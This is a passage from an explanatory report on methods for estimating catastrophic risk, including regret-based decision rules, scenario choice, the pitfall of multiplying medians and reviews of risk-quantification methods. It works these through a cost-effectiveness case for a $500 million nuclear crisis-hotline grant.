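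| With the extra future | 50 | 40 | 50 | – | Licensing |
| With the extra option | 50 | 55 | 65 | 70 | Reporting |

The defence fund has the largest regret of the four options, so nobody would choose it, yet adding it moves reporting from last place to first. A negotiator who wanted weak rules could exploit this by proposing a fund that nobody intended to set up.

Lempert and colleagues cite the statistician L. J. Savage, who described the rule in 1950 and listed its faults, including that people can manipulate it and that a very unlikely disaster can decide the result. Because of these faults, they use regret mainly to find weak points and leave the final choice to discussion.

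### Do the chosen futures hide probabilities?

Many forecasters object that this approach still relies on probabilities implicitly. Someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. GO-Science's six uncertainties would make 64 combinations even if each had only two possible values, and GO-Science developed five of them.

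The choice of scenarios can badly distort a plan. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a national list of American emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat. For their own study of AI crises, they looked for scenarios with every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended. This makes the choice easier to inspect, but someone still had to judge which features to use. They also rank government abilities partly by the share of scenarios in which each would help. Counting every scenario equally is still a way of weighting them, and splitting one scenario into two would change the result.

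People may find it easier to agree to include a future in an analysis than to agree on its probability. Those who disagree about whether a disaster has a 2% or a 12% chance can still agree to test a policy against it. Lempert and colleagues advise including doubtful futures at first, because leaving out an important one is usually a worse mistake than including an implausible one. If a doubtful future turns out to determine the result, people can examine it closely and remove it if it proves implausible.

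Different decision rules may also agree. In a pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, most rules ranked much the same abilities near the top, including coordinating government institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If that result held up, a government could start work on those abilities without settling the probabilities. But the team had rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, so the ranking is only illustrative.

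The better reply is to bring the probabilities in at the end. In the original table, staged powers has the best average score only if the fast future has a 40–50% chance and the scattered future has at most about a 13% chance. If all three futures were equally likely, it would have the worst average, 43 against 47 for each of the others. So the forecasters are right that a government that cares about average results can't avoid probabilities altogether, but it may not need a precise forecast. If everyone agrees that the scattered future has at least a 20% chance, they can reject staged powers without agreeing on the other odds.

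## How can several methods be combined on one question?

A rough probability is often enough for a decision, but estimating even that usually requires several methods, because an institution's adoption, survival, effect on behaviour and effect on risk leave different kinds of evidence.

| Part of the question | Method | Main strength | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Histories of negotiations | Show where talks broke down and what leaders said in private | Each case has only one outcome |
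| Adoption | Short-range forecasts | Forecasters have a track record | The record covers months, not decades |
| Adoption | Formal models | Show whether every party could gain from keeping a deal | Often allow several outcomes |
| Survival | Base rates of lifespans | Draw on hundreds of institutions | Depend on the reference class |
| Survival | Studies of path dependence | Identify who would defend the institution | Few cases, many rival explanations |
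| Effect on behaviour | Comparisons of members and non-members | Real governments with real stakes | States choose whether to join |
| Effect on behaviour | Experiments and wargames | Random assignment removes selection | Small stakes and short time spans |
| Effect on risk | Counts of near misses | More frequent than catastrophes | Nobody knows how near they were |
| Effect on risk | Expert forecasts of a policy's effect | Can address the exact institution | Nobody can check the answer |
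| All four | Scenarios and robust decision making | Expose weak assumptions | Do not supply probabilities |

### A $500 million grant

Suppose a funder is considering a $500 million grant to promote a crisis communications network among the nuclear-armed states. Williams and colleagues asked the participants in their nuclear survey how likely adoption would be if a nonprofit received that sum. The median expert's answer rose from 15% to 25%. Multiplying this gain by the experts' 5% risk of catastrophe by 2045, and by the 25% cut they expected from the network, gives

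$$(0.25 - 0.15) \times 0.05 \times 0.25 = 0.00125,$$

or 0.125 percentage points.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption without the grant | 15% | 10% |
| Chance of adoption with the grant | 25% | 18% |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Cut in risk from the network | 25% | 15% |
| Fall in risk from the grant | 0.125 points | 0.012 points |
| Cost per life saved, at 10 million deaths | $40,000 | $420,000 |

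The last row assumes 10 million deaths, the survey's threshold for a catastrophe. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a government using that standard would pay on either group's figures. A philanthropist might not, because the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best charities save a life for roughly $5,000. But if the average nuclear catastrophe killed 100 million people instead of 10 million, the experts' figure would drop to $4,000. The decision therefore depends as much on the death toll as on which group is right about the network.

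### Medians don't multiply

The sum above multiplies medians, which is convenient but can mislead. Here are three invented experts.

| | Risk | Cut from the network | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 60% | 0.6 points |
| Expert B | 5% | 10% | 0.5 points |
| Expert C | 20% | 25% | 5.0 points |
| Median | 5% | 25% | 0.6 points |

Multiplying the median risk by the median cut gives 1.25 points, about twice the median of the experts' own answers. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, warn of the same problem in surveys about AI, where people multiply a median chance of superintelligence by a median chance that it would cause extinction.

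It affects the nuclear survey too. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a cut in risk of 1.25 percentage points from the network, but when Williams and colleagues calculated each expert's cut in points, the median was 0.85, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.02 to 4.4. Similarly, the median chance of adoption rises from 15% to 25% with the money, but the median expert thought the money would multiply the chance by only 1.4, which would raise 15% to 21%. Using 0.85 points and 21% lowers the estimated cut in risk from the grant from 0.125 points to about 0.05. Making the same change with the superforecasters' figures lowers their estimate from 0.012 points to 0.003.

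The choice can change which policy looks best. Using the product of the experts' medians, spending the $500 million on failsafe reviews would lower the risk by 0.15 points, more than the network would. Using the alternative figures, the reviews would lower it by only about 0.04 points, less than the network would. The right procedure is to do the whole calculation separately for each expert and summarise only at the end. A funder who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should then take the average, not the median. In the invented example, the average is 2.0 points, and most of it comes from Expert C.

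### How have past hotlines done?

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct teletype link the following June. Miller (2021), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, notes that they kept and modernised it and that other nuclear rivals have adapted the idea. The link has now lasted 35 years beyond the end of the Soviet Union, so the main danger for a new network is probably not that it will be shut down.

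How leaders use a hotline is less predictable. In the Six-Day War of 1967, President Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were heading for the *Liberty*, an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its operations, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller acknowledges that states can use hotlines to make threats, but still considers them an inexpensive precaution.

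Governments sometimes don't take each other's calls. China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, and North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine calls that April. In May 2025, however, the Indian and Pakistani directors of military operations agreed by hotline to stop fighting. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) describes that conflict as the first between nuclear-armed states with large-scale air combat, missile strikes and drone strikes. American officials were also telephoning both governments, so the two sides might have reached the agreement without the hotline.

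Such a record is hard to score because, as Taylor and Bean find in *Close Calls*, institutions involved with hotlines hold several competing ideas of "communication". Kosygin's message was delivered clearly but may not have calmed the crisis, so whether it was a success depends on which of these a hotline is meant to do.

How much the network could reduce the risk also depends on how a nuclear war would start. Bunn separates accidents, miscalculation and unauthorised use from deliberate decisions, such as using one weapon to force an enemy to back down. A hotline should help most with misunderstandings. If these made up 60% of the risk, the network would have to prevent 42% of them to cut the total risk by 25%. If they made up 20%, preventing all of them would not be enough, and the network would also have to dissuade some leaders from using nuclear weapons deliberately.

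New technology could also weaken hotlines. In *Lost Signals*, Murphy (2026) asks whether leaders can still trust the existing ones. The question is fair, but the institute that published the report promotes a replacement, CATALINK. Williams and colleagues gave CATALINK as an example of the network in their survey.

### Adjusting the sum

Four pieces of evidence would lower the estimate.

Participants judged the effect of a network that exists by January 2030, but they estimated the chance of adoption by January 2033. If the risk is spread evenly over the years and the network helps only once it is running, a network adopted in January 2033 would have 12 years to work before 2045 instead of 15, so its benefit would be 0.80 times as large.

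The network could close early. About 80% of international organisations last at least 20 years. At that rate, the network would be open for an average of 94% of those 12 years.

The network may fall into disuse while it is still open. Among the trade organisations in Gray's study that had not closed, "zombies" accounted for about 42% of the years. If the same share applied here, the network would be working for only about 58% of the time it is open. Trade organisations are a poor match for hotlines, so it would be much better to count the crises in which a hotline existed and those in which leaders used it.

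Imagine 100 possible futures. By the experts' figures, governments adopt the network in 15 of them without the grant and in 25 with it, so the grant makes a difference in only ten. Because of selection, those ten are probably futures in which relations are fairly good and the risk is already low. In the earlier invented example, a working network cut the risk by 1.3 percentage points if imposed everywhere, but by only 0.57 points among the governments that chose it. If the ten futures resembled the cases of those governments, the multiplier would be 0.57/1.3, or about 0.44.

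| Adjustment | Multiply by | Experts (points) | Superforecasters (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.125 | 0.012 |
| Timing | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Closure | 0.94 | 0.094 | 0.009 |
| Disuse | 0.58 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Selection | 0.44 | 0.024 | 0.002 |

The cost per life rises to about $210,000 on the experts' figures and $2.2 million on the superforecasters'. These estimates are probably too high. Some participants had already allowed for unanswered calls, so the table counts disuse twice for them, and the selection figure comes from an invented example. A government that values a life at $10 million would still pay. On the experts' figures, the average catastrophe would have to kill more than 400 million people for the cost per life to match that of GiveWell's best charities.

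### When does agreement add confidence?

Suppose four methods each estimate the network's effect with a standard error of 10 percentage points. If the correlation between any two methods' errors is $\rho$, the standard error of their average is

$$10\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{4}}.$$

If the four methods' errors are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$), averaging halves the error from 10 to 5. If the correlation is 0.8, averaging only reduces the error to 9.2, so using all four methods is barely more accurate than using one.

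Methods that rely on the same few cases are likely to have correlated errors. Many participants in the nuclear survey cited the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that communication matters. The same crisis led to the first hotline, appears in lists of near misses and influences the scenarios that wargame designers write. If a historian, a forecaster and a wargamer all conclude that hotlines help, they may all be relying on that one event. A simple check is to ask each of them how much their estimate would change without the Cuban case.

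Agreement between methods is much more persuasive when they would go wrong for different reasons. A laboratory experiment on whether hotlines reduce escalation can mislead because the stakes are small, and a comparison of real governments can mislead because cautious governments choose to have hotlines. If both showed that hotlines reduce escalation, a sceptic would have to explain each result separately, because neither problem could account for both.

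Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel proposed in 2013 that researchers give the results of every method to a panel of experts, who would make an overall judgment. Beard and colleagues object that this would blend quite different perspectives into one and could introduce new bias. Their worry is reasonable, but a funder has to reach one decision. Recording the separate estimates alongside the panel's would preserve most of what is lost by blending them.

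### Rating the methods

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard that could end civilisation or humanity. They sorted the methods behind these claims, and some promising methods nobody had yet applied, into ten groups and rated each group on four criteria.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
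| Abstract arguments about humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgment | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
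| Weighted averages of opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A *fault tree* maps the combinations of failures that would lead to a disaster, and a *Bayesian network* can also show how one failure makes another more likely. In the Delphi technique, the best-known form of structured questioning, experts give estimates, read one another's anonymous reasons and then revise their estimates. Beard and colleagues want researchers to use such techniques more, especially for AI, where every estimate they found relied on subjective opinion.

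The ratings are informal judgments, and how well researchers apply a method can matter more than which one they pick. In a dispute over experiments with dangerous flu viruses, two sets of scientists used the same simple model and reached probabilities that differed by a factor of more than ten million. The table rates averaged surveys low for usefulness, but the nuclear survey is better than other surveys of this type because the median participant spent nine hours on it and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

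Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) published a reply, which he summarises in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. Baum points out that a catastrophe counts as existential only if it is severe enough, so its probability is

$$P(\text{event}) \times P(\text{severe enough, given the event}).$$

Most studies in the review estimated the chance of an event, such as a nuclear war, but not the chance that civilisation would collapse afterwards. Baum also observes that the methods with better results are harder to use, and concludes that good risk analysis has no shortcuts. Finally, he argues that a number is worth producing only if it could change a decision. An action that lowers a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. The grant does have a downside, because the $500 million could be spent on something else, so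 the calculation is worth doing here.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use but think researchers could easily improve on both. Their original review supports this view, citing evidence that a few hours of training can make most people's estimates of their own uncertainty reliable. Few of the people who had published personal estimates of existential risk reported such training.

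### Who decides which risks count?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise the field more fundamentally, arguing that it grew out of a "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines the views that the best outcome has the most total well-being, that humans should use technology to become something greater, and that effects on the far future matter most. Under the field's early definition of existential risk, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe. Most people would probably disagree, so Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the chance of extinction or mass death separately from the question of which futures are good.

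Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field's methods. Researchers tend to study hazards one at a time and ask whether each could kill everyone, whereas real disasters spread through weak infrastructure, poor responses and other disasters. Calculations of expected value can multiply a tiny, poorly known probability by an enormous number of future people and so justify almost anything. Measures against a risk can also create new dangers, as when governments keep emergency powers after the emergency. Their main remedy is to make the field more democratic by bringing in more varied people and putting its policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

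Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the nuclear survey, because its threshold of 10 million deaths requires no view about the far future. Words can also mislead more than numbers, which is a good answer to the complaint that numbers give false certainty. Williams and colleagues recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military chiefs put the chance of success at 30% but told President Kennedy it was "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. Beard and colleagues add that nobody can set priorities among risks without some estimate of their size.

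Some of the evidence for the democratic remedy is weak. Cremer and Kemp rely partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which they take to show that a diverse group is more accurate than a group of better individuals. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem has little mathematical content and can't support such claims. Cremer and Kemp also cite the ENMOD convention as a sign that states can hold back a technology, although American research on weather weapons might have declined without the convention.

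Their warning about new dangers applies to the hotline. None of the 96 experts or 37 superforecasters who judged it expected it to raise the risk of catastrophe, but some mentioned that a state could use it to spread false information, and that leaders might take more chances in a crisis if they believed they could always talk their way out. The panel's unanimity may reflect a shared blind spot, which a more varied panel might have caught.

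Citizens' assemblies seem better suited to questions of value than to estimating probabilities. In a sample of the American public, the median estimate of the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 was 10%, twice the experts' figure, and there is no particular reason to prefer the public's estimate. But nuclear experts have no special authority on how much to spend, or what to give up, to avoid such a catastrophe.

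### Making the work checkable

Writing down definitions is the easiest improvement. When Williams and colleagues asked about a summit between two rival governments, they specified a planned meeting of the heads of government before 1 January 2030 and excluded conversations on the sidelines of a larger conference. For the number of nuclear warheads, they named the data source and said what would happen if it stopped publishing. For questions without data, such as whether nuclear and conventional forces have become more entangled, they planned to ask at least five experts and go with the majority.

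A funder could do the same for the grant and record its forecasts in public before spending anything, so that nobody can adjust them later. Each forecast should come with a note on how good the evidence is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses separate terms for likelihood and confidence. These are possible indicators for the network.

| Review date | Indicator | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
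| End of 2028 | Engineers from all nine nuclear-armed states have attended a technical meeting | Adoption |
| January 2033 | All nine states have a working terminal | Adoption |
| Every year after that | Each state answers at least 95% of daily test calls within ten minutes | Disuse |
| After each crisis | The leaders involved exchanged a message within six hours | Effect on behaviour |

Daily test calls are useful because they reveal before a crisis that a line is no longer in use. South Korea knew on the first day that North Korea had stopped answering, because the two sides had been calling each other every morning and afternoon.

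Review dates can also save money. Suppose the funder pays $100 million at first and the other $400 million only if the technical meeting takes place by the end of 2028. If the meeting has a 35% chance of happening by then, the expected cost falls from $500 million to $240 million. No benefit is lost, provided the first payment is enough to fund the work up to the meeting and governments would never adopt the network without the meeting. The funder should publish the rule before making the first payment, because people who have already spent $100 million will be tempted to count a meeting of six states as good enough.
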